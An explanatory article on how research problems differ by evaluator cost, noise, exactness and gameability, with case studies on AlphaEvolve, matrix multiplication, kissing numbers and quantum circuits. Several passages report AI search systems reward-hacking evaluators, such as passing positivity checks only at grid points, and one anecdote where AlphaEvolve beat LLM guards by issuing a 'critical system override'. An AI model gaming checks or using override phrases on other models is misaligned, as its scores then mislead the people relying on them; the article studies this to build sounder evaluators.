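# Classifying research problems by how their solutions can be scored: cost, noise, exactness and gameability

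## What an evaluator is and the four ways evaluators differ

Automated discovery systems look for new algorithms, designs and mathematical objects by trying a very large number of proposals and keeping those that score well. A language model usually writes the proposals. Each proposal is called a *candidate* and might be a program, a circuit, a set of points or a method for training a neural network. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score, which can be a program, a measurement, a laboratory experiment, another model or a person.

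Research problems differ in the evaluators they allow. A computer can check a new way of multiplying two matrices instantly and with certainty, while a person needs hours to judge a research paper, and the next reader may disagree. The search uses only the score to compare candidates, so a weakness in the evaluator affects the result.

### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Before a run, the user writes a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then repeats five steps.

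1. It draws a parent program and a few others, as inspiration, from a database of past candidates.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs and their scores.
3. A language model writes changes to the parent.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program enters the database with its score, and the better scorers supply the material for later prompts.

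The database also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. The evaluator can be very short. In a search for large graphs with a given property, it runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

Often the candidate is a program that searches for the object. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They gave each candidate program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and scored the program by that object. One slow call to a language model then produces a program that may quickly try millions of objects.

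Other parts of the loop have changed since. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code with tools) decide which past candidates to reread, a choice that earlier systems left to a fixed rule. The evaluator stays in a separate container that the agent cannot enter. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that builds the prompts, but the customer has to supply the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

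### The score equation

The score of a candidate *x* splits into three parts:

S(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e

V(x) is the *true value*, meaning how good the candidate is by the standard its users care about. The other two terms, b(x) and e, are systematic and random error, as defined by JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement science. Systematic error, b(x), stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement. It may differ from one candidate to the next, but the same candidate gets the same b every time. Random error, e, varies unpredictably between repetitions, and its average is generally taken to be zero.

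Suppose the evaluator scores one candidate *n* times and takes the mean. If the repetitions are independent and e has standard deviation σ, the random part of the mean has standard deviation σ/√n, so four repetitions halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The systematic part is b(x) in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce it.

Four properties of evaluators follow.

- **Evaluation cost** is the time, computing power or money that one score takes. It does not appear in the equation, but it decides how many candidates a search can try and how many repetitions it can afford.
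- **Noise** is the size of e: how much the score varies when the evaluator scores the same candidate again.
- **Exactness** means that b(x) and e are zero for every candidate, so that the score equals the true value.
- **Gameability** is how far a search can raise the score without raising the true value, which in the equation means finding candidates with a large b(x). Lucky draws of e can also lift a score, but a fresh scoring exposes them.

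### An invented example: one delivery route

A firm sends a van to twenty addresses every day along a 60-kilometre route and wants a shorter one. Each candidate is a route, and its true value is the number of kilometres it saves, or zero if it misses an address, since the firm could not use such a route. Here are six evaluators for this problem.

| Evaluator | Cost | Noise | Exact | Gameable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
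| A program adds up the road distances and gives zero to any route that misses an address | milliseconds | none | yes | no |
| The same program without the check for missed addresses | milliseconds | none | no | yes |
| The first program, with distances from a faulty map service that adds a new random error at each request | milliseconds | about 2 km | no | no |
| A driver with a perfect odometer and a checklist of addresses drives the route | a morning | none | yes | no |
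| The same driver, but the office deducts 3 km from every score | a morning | none | no | no |
| The driver with the odometer and no checklist | a morning | none | no | yes |

Without the check, a route that never leaves the depot scores 60 despite being worth nothing, so b is 60. The evaluator that requires a morning's driving has the same flaw as the program if it lacks a checklist. The 3-kilometre deduction makes every score wrong but does no harm, because it shifts all the scores equally and preserves their order. Without the check, the program with the faulty map would be both noisy and gameable. The properties are independent, except that an exact evaluator by definition has no noise and cannot be gamed.

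### What selection does to the errors

A search keeps whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from a high V, a high b or a lucky e. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting inflation. When one evaluator scores N candidates and the best score wins, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by

σ · √(1 − λ) · m(N)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the whole error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and m(N) is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That last factor is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. So if the faulty map service scores a hundred equally good routes, λ is zero and the winner looks about 5 kilometres better than it is. Scoring every route sixteen times brings this down to about 1.3 kilometres, at sixteen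 times the cost.

The formula assumes normally distributed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from almost the same equation, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy, but also covers discrepancies that can be extreme. Optimizing the measure does little damage when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but when it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top-ranked candidates. Missing checks tend to produce extreme errors, as with the route that stays in the depot.

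*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an optimizer can exploit a defect in an evaluator without understanding it. The optimizer only has to produce behaviour that exploits the defect now and then, and favour that behaviour when it appears.

Making an evaluator deterministic, so that it always gives the same candidate the same score, therefore sets e to zero but does not reduce b(x). Georgiev and colleagues give an example using a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. They told AlphaEvolve to find a method for grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting method is optimal for every perfect square and erratic at other sizes. The scores had no noise, but they measured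 something narrower than the task in the prompt.

Evaluators can also have much cruder errors. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that one evaluator from earlier work, for a signal-processing task, did not check the length of the output, so a candidate that returned just two samples scored 0.9259. Even after they enforced the length, the exact right answer scored only 0.727, because the formula penalizes the true signal for its own oscillations. An overly smooth output could score higher, so a search that found the right answer could well discard it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones.

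In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) treated gameability as a yes-or-no property. A *proxy* is a score used in place of a true value that is hard to measure. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. They proved that, over the full range of possible behaviours, only trivial proxies meet this definition, such as a score that never changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive because almost every proxy fails it. That seems right, at least for classifying problems, where it is more useful to know how much a search can inflate an evaluator's score, and how easily.

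### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei published a shorter checklist in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* in July 2025. Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He means five things by "easy to check."

| Wei's property | Meaning | Place among the four |
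|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | None; it says that V exists |
| Fast to verify | A few seconds per solution | Evaluation cost |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions at the same time | Evaluation cost |
| Low noise | The check correlates tightly with the quality of the solution | Noise and exactness together |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | None; it concerns how finely S distinguishes candidates |

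The entry "low noise" is troublesome because a weak correlation between score and quality can come from either e or b. More repetitions reduce e, but b calls for a different evaluator. A strong correlation can also mislead. The program without the check matches the true value on every complete delivery route, but its error appears on incomplete routes, which a search will eventually produce.

The list does not include gameability as a separate item, and this omission matters most in the setting Wei likes best, where the goal is to solve a single problem. Wei points out that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to that problem without harm, since researchers often want only that one answer and don't need a method that works elsewhere. This is true if the evaluator is exact, but with any other evaluator the search can overfit to b.

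Continuous reward also has a drawback, which is that it can give credit to useless candidates. A *graded score* ranks imperfect candidates, so it gives a search much more guidance than a bare pass or fail. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five. Such a program may be useless to its user, so the partial credit is a deliberate b(x), added to guide the search. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* shows how to limit its effect. For a program that plays matches, the score is the number of wins plus a weight below one times the share of available points, so that no number of points can outrank another win.

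### Google's tests for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* lists three considerations for deciding which problems customers should bring. Two concern the candidate solutions. It must be possible to write the problem as a program, and Google says this excludes protein structures, genomic data and images. The space of possible designs must also be large and hard to search, because older methods already find exact solutions when the objective is linear or convex. Only the remaining consideration concerns the evaluator. It requires that someone can measure a candidate's performance, typically in a few minutes.

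Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* requires that a program produce the score, with no person judging candidates, and that the same candidate always get the same score. One evaluation should take about ten minutes or less. If the full measurement takes longer, a quicker check on every candidate can identify which ones to measure fully. These rules explicitly cover evaluation cost and noise.

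Google Cloud's requirements partly cover exactness. One is that the score must rise whenever the solution actually improves, which the delivery firm's flat 3-kilometre deduction satisfies and the missing check violates. But a customer can verify this only for existing candidates, and the search will produce new ones.

Human judges were already excluded in 2025, when Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that their reliance on automated scoring put tasks requiring manual experimentation "out of our scope". They worked on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems. They did not rule out slow evaluations, and thought it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. *Janus* (2026) contrasts scientific measurements, which can take hours or days, with the checks for AlphaEvolve's mathematical examples, which take under a second. Google now lets customers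 run the evaluator wherever they can measure the objective, so an automated instrument could in principle supply the score.

For goals that depend on taste, Google Cloud suggests having an expert repeatedly choose the better of two outputs, fitting a statistical model to the choices, and using that model as the score. This removes the expert's day-to-day inconsistency, but any error in the fitted model remains as b. Google Cloud advises against having a language model score candidates directly from a list of criteria, saying such scores are slow, noisy and quick to game. Georgiev and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they had cheap language models play the guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. A logically perfect strategy earned $83 on average because its convoluted questions confused the guards. AlphaEvolve eventually earned the full $110 by announcing a "critical system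 override" and ordering the guards to tell the truth.

The three suitability considerations do not include gameability, which Google treats on another page, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, as something to manage once a project is under way. For candidates that exploit the evaluator, the page prescribes fixed random seeds, which make every run use the same "random" numbers, and a test of the winners on data the search never saw. Fixing the seed makes the score repeatable, but the luck of that seed is then the same in every run, so by JCGM's definition it moves from e into b. A search can then tune candidates to the seed, and only a *held-out check*, a second evaluation that the search could not optimize against, can reveal this. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of automated search for ranking systems, recommends measuring the noise before starting the loop and letting a held-out audit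 decide which discoveries count.

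## Matrix multiplication and point arrangements: exact scores in under a second

An evaluator can be exact when the candidate is a finite mathematical object and the score is a count. Two examples are multiplying small matrices with as few multiplications as possible and fitting as many balls as possible around a central ball. A short program checks that the candidate is valid and counts the multiplications or the balls, usually in under a second. AlphaEvolve set a record on each problem in May 2025.

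### Multiplying matrices

The ordinary method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications of numbers, two for each entry of the result. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Strassen multiplied sums and differences of entries and combined the products so that the unwanted terms cancel. The top-right entry of the result, for example, uses two of the seven products:

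a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves the correct entry. Both products are also used in other entries, and this reuse saves a multiplication. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving compounds. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, and Strassen's method applied at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, against 64 for the ordinary method.

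A scheme of this kind is a list of multiplications, each with three sets of coefficients. The first set weights the entries of A in the first factor, the second weights the entries of B in the second factor, and the third weights the product in each entry of the result. A program checks a 4×4 scheme in four steps.

1. It sets up a table with one slot for every choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 slots, all starting at zero.
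2. For each multiplication in the list and each slot, it multiplies the three matching coefficients and adds the product to the slot.
3. It compares the finished table with the *target tensor*, the table for true matrix multiplication. The target has a 1 in the 64 slots where the product of the two entries belongs in that entry of the result, and a 0 everywhere else.
4. If all 4,096 slots agree, the score is the number of multiplications in the list. If even one slot differs, the scheme is wrong.

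For a list of 48 multiplications, the second step adds up about 200,000 terms. The program compares formulas rather than multiplying particular matrices, so a scheme that passes is correct for every pair of matrices.

Novikov and colleagues kept the arithmetic exact by rounding every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before the check. AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that search for schemes by gradually adjusting the coefficients. The evaluator scored each program by the shortest list it found and by the share of its random starts that reached that length. That share depends on which random starts the evaluator uses, so a program's score is partly random, unlike a scheme's.

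One of these programs found a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Nobody had got below 49 for real or complex numbers in the 56 years since Strassen's algorithm, although an earlier AI system had reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, a 49-multiplication scheme takes roughly n^2.807 multiplications and a 48-multiplication scheme roughly n^2.792. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes, but for 3×3 matrices it only matched the best known count of 23.

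The record for 4×4 matrices was still 48 multiplications in the autumn of 2026. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers within about a month. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, confirmed a family of 48-multiplication schemes on all 4,096 slots but did not find one with fewer multiplications.

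Mathematicians have been asking how few multiplications are needed, and the count measures that directly. For an engineer who wants speed or accuracy, the count is a proxy, because it leaves out the additions, the running time on a real chip and the rounding errors that build up in ordinary computer arithmetic. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves accuracy but keeps the count at 48, so the evaluator above would score it no better than its predecessors.

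### Balls around a ball

In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed how many balls of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping. Newton thought the answer was 12, and Gregory suspected 13. Mathematicians call the largest possible number the *kissing number* and study it in any number of dimensions.

The centres of the touching balls are enough to describe an arrangement. If the balls have diameter d and the central ball is centred at the origin, each of these centres lies at distance d from the origin, and any two must be at least d apart. The check is therefore that all the points are the same distance from the origin and no two are closer together than that distance.

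In three dimensions, there are 12 points of the form (±1, ±1, 0), (±1, 0, ±1) or (0, ±1, ±1), each at distance √2 from the origin. They form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and only four different distances occur among those pairs.

| Distance | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| √2 | 24 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 12 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) |
| √6 | 24 | (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) |
| √8 | 6 | (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) |

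The smallest distance equals the length, so the arrangement is valid and its score is 12. A program would compare the squared distances (2, 4, 6 and 8) with the squared length (2), which needs no rounding because they are all whole numbers. Listing a point twice to raise the score would make the arrangement invalid, because the two copies would be at distance zero.

The check is the same in 11 dimensions, with 11 coordinates per point. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had found an arrangement of 592 points, according to *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT. AlphaEvolve found one with 593, which has 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs to check. That record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where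 AI agents submit solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. Agents there reached 594 and then 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cited 604 as the record for dimension 11 in late September 2026.

The simple check becomes slow for Yang and colleagues' arrangement in 55 dimensions, which has 53,301,140 points and therefore about 1.4 quadrillion pairs. Checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take more than two weeks. Yang and colleagues instead used the arrangement's regular structure to prove the distances correct for whole classes of points at once. By November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) had raised the record in 55 dimensions.

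### Sixty-seven problems, and why the candidates are search programs

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, including the kissing number. Most of them ask for a *construction*, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. For example, the 593 points prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it in several cases, but it fell short in others even though the answers were easy to check. On an earlier set of just over 50 problems, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

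Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal already, but the new records often were not. EinsteinArena listed 15 problems in May 2026, and its agents had improved the best known score on 11 of them. AlphaEvolve had held the previous record on nine of those 11. Some of the gains are tiny, such as a ratio of distances that fell from 12.889266 to 12.889230. The evaluator is exact, so even a gain this small can't be due to noise.

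Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an object, because checking an object takes much less time than calling a language model. Suppose a check takes a millisecond and a call takes ten seconds. If the model writes each object itself, the system checks one object every ten seconds. A conventional local search, which makes a small random change and keeps it if the score rises, would check 10,000 objects in the same time and would often do better simply by checking more objects. But if the model writes a search program that runs for 100 seconds, a single call leads to 100,000 checks. If each check took ten minutes, the same program could not finish one.

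Each new program starts from the best object so far and is scored on how much it improves that object. Programs that make large changes therefore tend to score highest early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments score highest later. The final object often comes from a chain of several programs that are hard to interpret, but this doesn't affect its validity because the check is the same for every program.

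This kind of search is cheap. On one problem about overlapping functions, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, for $15 to $30 per case.

Even with a perfect evaluator, the search depended on its users. In a problem about small point sets in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve at first found sets clearly worse than the known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then ran it again and mentioned in the prompt that a better size was possible, without saying how to reach it. AlphaEvolve improved at once and eventually reached that size. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem's field got much better results than other users.

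### A construction proves one side of a bound

The 604 points prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 604. Proving that 605 is impossible requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement, so no number of failed searches for 605 is enough.

Proving that an arrangement is optimal can be far harder than constructing it. Placing 12 balls around a central one in three dimensions is trivial, as Quanta Magazine (2025) notes, but mathematicians did not prove that a 13th cannot fit until 1952, 258 years after Newton and Gregory discussed the problem. The exact kissing number is known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. Elsewhere, records can stand for a long time without anyone knowing whether they are optimal. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) notes that dimensions 5, 6 and 7 are still open.

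| Quantity | What a construction has proved | What a general argument has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 3 dimensions | at least 12 | at most 12 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | at least 604 | at most 868 |
| Most 1s in an 11×21 grid (rule below) | at least 116 | at most 116 |
| Growth exponent of matrix multiplication | at most 9/4 | at least 9/4 (proof only partly checked by computer) |

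The upper bound of 868 follows from figures in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026). A search that scores arrangements can raise the lower bound of 604, but it can't improve the upper bound.

The 11×21 grid comes from Bhan and colleagues. They tried to fit as many 1s as possible into grids of 0s and 1s, under the rule that no three rows and three columns may have 1s at all nine crossings. Other mathematicians had already proved upper limits on the number of 1s for 44 open cases. The new grids reached the limit in three cases, which settled the maximum. In the other 41 a gap remains, and Bhan and colleagues cannot tell whether better grids exist or the limits are too high.

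The growth exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that describes the number of operations for very large n×n matrices. OpenAI's models found a method with exponent 9/4, which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained in October 2026. Establishing this upper bound took more than a table of coefficients, because the method has to work for matrices of every size. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint arguing for the matching lower bound, which would mean that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked part of the argument.

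A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), gives the theorem's lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For n = 4 that is only 12, so the theorem leaves open whether a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications exists.

AI systems can also help prove that something is impossible, but this requires a different evaluator. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (Ganesh, 2026) studied Kochen–Specker sets, which are finite sets of directions in space that physicists use to show that quantum measurements cannot all have predetermined results. To prove that every such set has at least 25 directions, an AI agent had to rule out every smaller set. It reduced the case of 24 directions to 1,748,733 structures and verified that none of them yields a Kochen–Specker set. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed that the programs doing the checking were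 sound. Missing a single structure would have left the theorem unproved, whereas a kissing arrangement with one ball too few still proves a slightly weaker bound.

### Exact scores that give a search no direction

An exact score can be useless for most of a search. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They wanted to maximize the number of touching cylinders and could have used that number as the score. But two long cylinders of radius 1 touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart. An arrangement in which every pair misses by a thousandth would score zero, the same as a hopeless one, and almost any small change to either would leave the score at zero. They instead used a continuous score based on the distances between axes, and the search was faster and more successful.

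The kissing problem has the same difficulty, since an arrangement of 594 points is either valid or not. Following AlphaEvolve, Bianchi and colleagues scaled every point to length 2 and scored arrangements by their total overlap:

penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance)

Two points 1.99 apart add 0.01 to the penalty, and two points 3 apart add nothing. A valid arrangement has a penalty of exactly zero. The agents' early attempts at 594 points stalled at 0.156, until one agent found a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119. Other agents then reduced that to about 10⁻¹⁰ and eventually to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

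A penalty of 10⁻⁵⁰ is still not zero, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and cannot reliably distinguish it from zero, so Bianchi and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluator to use 80 digits. Finally, an agent noticed that most of the products between points were close to simple whole numbers. It replaced those products with the whole numbers, which gave an arrangement that the evaluator could confirm exactly.

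Near misses do not always lead to valid arrangements. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) presents 841 valid points in 12 dimensions and a set of 842 that almost works. In a valid arrangement, the directions to any two points differ by at least 60 degrees, but the closest pair in the larger set is about 59.94 degrees apart. Attempts to widen that angle to 60 degrees had failed, so the larger set proves nothing about the kissing number. The graded score is a good guide for the search, but only the pass-or-fail check can establish a record.

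Bhan and colleagues separated these two jobs by having each program produce two grids. The first earned points for its 1s only if it broke no rule. The second earned partial credit for having fewer violations than a random grid with as many 1s, so that promising but invalid ideas could survive.

For matrix multiplication, Agarwal measured how large a region without improvement can be. In one 48-multiplication scheme, replacing 12 or fewer multiplications never brings the total below 48. A search that starts there and changes a few multiplications at a time therefore cannot lower the count until it has replaced at least 13 of the 48, if a shorter scheme exists at all.

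### Conditions that hold only where the evaluator looks

Some problems require a condition to hold at infinitely many points, and an evaluator that tests only some of them is no longer exact. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The best answer is the function that is zero everywhere. Now suppose that the evaluator computes the average correctly but tests the condition only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

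f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

At every tested point, 10x is a whole number, so the sine is zero and the function passes. It is negative everywhere else and averages −1/2, which beats the true optimum. Multiplying it by a thousand lowers the average to −500, and larger multipliers lower it without limit. The function fails on a grid ten times finer, since f(0.05) = −1, but −sin²(100πx) passes on that grid too.

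Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when it was supposed to hold everywhere.

One remedy is to restrict the candidates so that a finite test is complete. AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena both worked on a problem about non-negative functions on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The goal is to minimize the highest value of the function's convolution with itself, divided by the square of the area under the function. The convolution measures how much the function overlaps a mirrored and shifted copy of itself. The constant function 1 has area 1/2 and a highest overlap of 1/2, so its ratio is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The evaluator accepts only step functions, which are constant on each of many equal intervals. The overlap of such a function consists of straight segments between grid points, so checking the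 grid points always finds its highest value. By May 2026 EinsteinArena's agents had reduced the ratio to 1.5028609, and because the test is complete for step functions, this figure is a valid upper bound on the smallest ratio possible among all functions in the problem.

The other remedy is to prove that a solution works. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method of producing small point sets with a certain property in arithmetic modulo p, for infinitely many primes p. The evaluator could test the method on only a finite number of primes. For the three-dimensional version, Google's Deep Think model derived a proof that the method always works, and AlphaProof translated it into a form that Lean could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked them by hand.

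*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a search in which a perfect score led to a false conjecture. Geometers repair badly behaved points on a shape by repeating a standard operation, and in some settings nobody has proved that the process always ends. A proof could use a ranking function, a measure of the remaining difficulty that keeps falling as the process continues. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for one, scoring candidates on a fixed list of example shapes. In the first few runs, some candidates exploited the scoring by using a quantity that tracked the number of steps, which changes whether or not the shape improves. After Bérczi removed that information, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on all 71 examples. Bérczi based a conjecture on it, then found a counterexample. A search using 100 examples, including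 the counterexamples, produced a new function with no violations. It led to new conjectures, which remain unproved.

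## Quantum circuits: operation counts are exact, but correctness cannot be tested by running the circuit

A program can fully check a 4×4 matrix multiplication scheme by comparing only 4,096 coefficients. A quantum circuit is also a finite list of operations, so a program can count them exactly. Confirming that the circuit computes the right function is much harder, because the work of simulating it can double with each added qubit.

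Two groups published evaluators for this problem in the autumn of 2026. Researchers at Harvard and Anthropic limited their search to circuits that an ordinary computer can run on sampled inputs. Researchers at Google allowed a much wider range of circuits but required a machine-checked proof of each circuit's correctness and resource use.

### Counting gates and simulating them

A *qubit* is the quantum version of a bit and can hold a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1. A circuit applies a sequence of operations, or gates, to its qubits. A *Toffoli gate* flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Engineers can build it using several smaller gates called *T gates*. On error-corrected quantum computers, Toffoli and T gates account for much of the resources a circuit uses, so the usual measures of resource use are the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli or T gates. A program can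 count both in one pass through the circuit, multiplying a block's gate count by the number of times the block repeats.

Simulating a circuit on a classical computer becomes impractical as qubits are added, because the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe. For 40 qubits that is about 1.1 trillion numbers, or nearly 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each, and this covers only one input. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) puts the limit for checking a general circuit on a classical computer at roughly 40 qubits. One of Google's circuits uses 5,616 qubits just to represent a molecule, and describing their state would take 2⁵⁶¹⁶ numbers, a count with almost 1,700 digits. Checking a general circuit is also QMA-complete, so it is probably hard even for a quantum computer.

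No one can run the large circuits on real hardware yet, either. Today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many useful algorithms, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). Older optimization software avoids the need for testing by applying only rewriting rules known to preserve a circuit's function. But *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) points out that this restricts the software to variations on the starting circuit.

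### Running the circuit on sampled inputs

Gu and colleagues at Harvard and Anthropic gave Claude plain-language descriptions of eight circuits from fields such as chemistry and number theory. Claude wrote each candidate circuit as a Python program, and a separate evaluator returned the errors and a score, which was the number of Toffoli gates times the largest number of qubits in use at once.

The evaluator is fast because of the kind of circuit it accepts. 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, describes the method from the published code. For each sampled input, the evaluator follows one string of bits and a plus or minus sign through the circuit, so it never has to store the full quantum state. At the end it checks three things:

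- The output bits are correct.
- The sign (the *phase*) is correct.
- Every qubit that held temporary results is back at 0.

A circuit can return the right bits and still be wrong because of a sign error. Suppose one should leave a qubit unchanged but adds a minus sign whenever the qubit is 1. It returns the right bit for 0 and for 1, so an evaluator that compared only the bits would pass it. But given an equal superposition of the two, it returns "0 minus 1" instead of "0 plus 1", and a later gate can turn that difference into the opposite answer.

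Leftover temporary results do similar damage. A quantum circuit can't simply overwrite them, and any that remain stay entangled with the output and disturb later steps. Clearing them takes extra gates and keeping them takes extra qubits, so a search would soon find circuits that skip the clearing if the evaluator did not check for it.

One of the eight tasks is adding two points on an elliptic curve with 256-bit numbers, an operation used in cryptography. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the evaluator samples 100,000 and accepts a circuit that fails on at most 20 of them, or 0.02%. One circuit that passed uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits.

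Some of the failures are deliberate. Point addition requires a modular inverse, which is a reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The new circuit computes the inverse in 533 rounds, although an input can need up to 590. Stopping at 533 saves almost 10% of the rounds, but the few inputs that need more may fail. Gu and colleagues prove the 590-round bound in Lean. 林 notes that their proof does not cover the full circuit or its gate count, so the evidence for the full circuit is the sampled test.

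If the samples in that test are independent, a circuit that fails on 0.03% of all inputs has about a 3.5% chance of passing, and one that fails on 0.05% has roughly a one-in-a-million chance. A search that submits many borderline circuits could get one through by luck, but that circuit would be only slightly over the limit. The test does not control which inputs fail. This is acceptable for an algorithm that works on a superposition of many inputs and tolerates a small overall error, but not for a user who needs the right answer on one particular input.

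In seven of the eight tasks, the search reduced both the Toffoli count and the qubit count relative to the best known circuits. Anthropic describes some of the improvements as tenfold or more. In the eighth task, modular inversion, the search found a new design with a better trade-off between gates and qubits. 林 reports that the task's documentation lists several such trade-offs without naming one as the baseline.

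Sampling works for more than these eight tasks. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits* explains that in many quantum algorithms the most resource-intensive subroutines do not use arbitrary quantum interference internally, so classical tests can check them. In a public competition on point addition, a test program checked each entry in seconds. More than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents cut the Toffoli count roughly in half.

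### Replacing the test with a proof

The restriction to testable subroutines excludes complete simulations of molecules, which depend on interference throughout. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) worked on these simulations at Google. They specified each problem in Lean, and teams of Gemini 4 agents had to supply a circuit and a proof that it met the specification using a stated number of operations.

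Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every logical step. *Co-Designing Quantum Codes with Transversal Diagonal Gates via Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument. Such gaps are easy to detect. The evaluator checks the proof and reads off the operation count without running the circuit.

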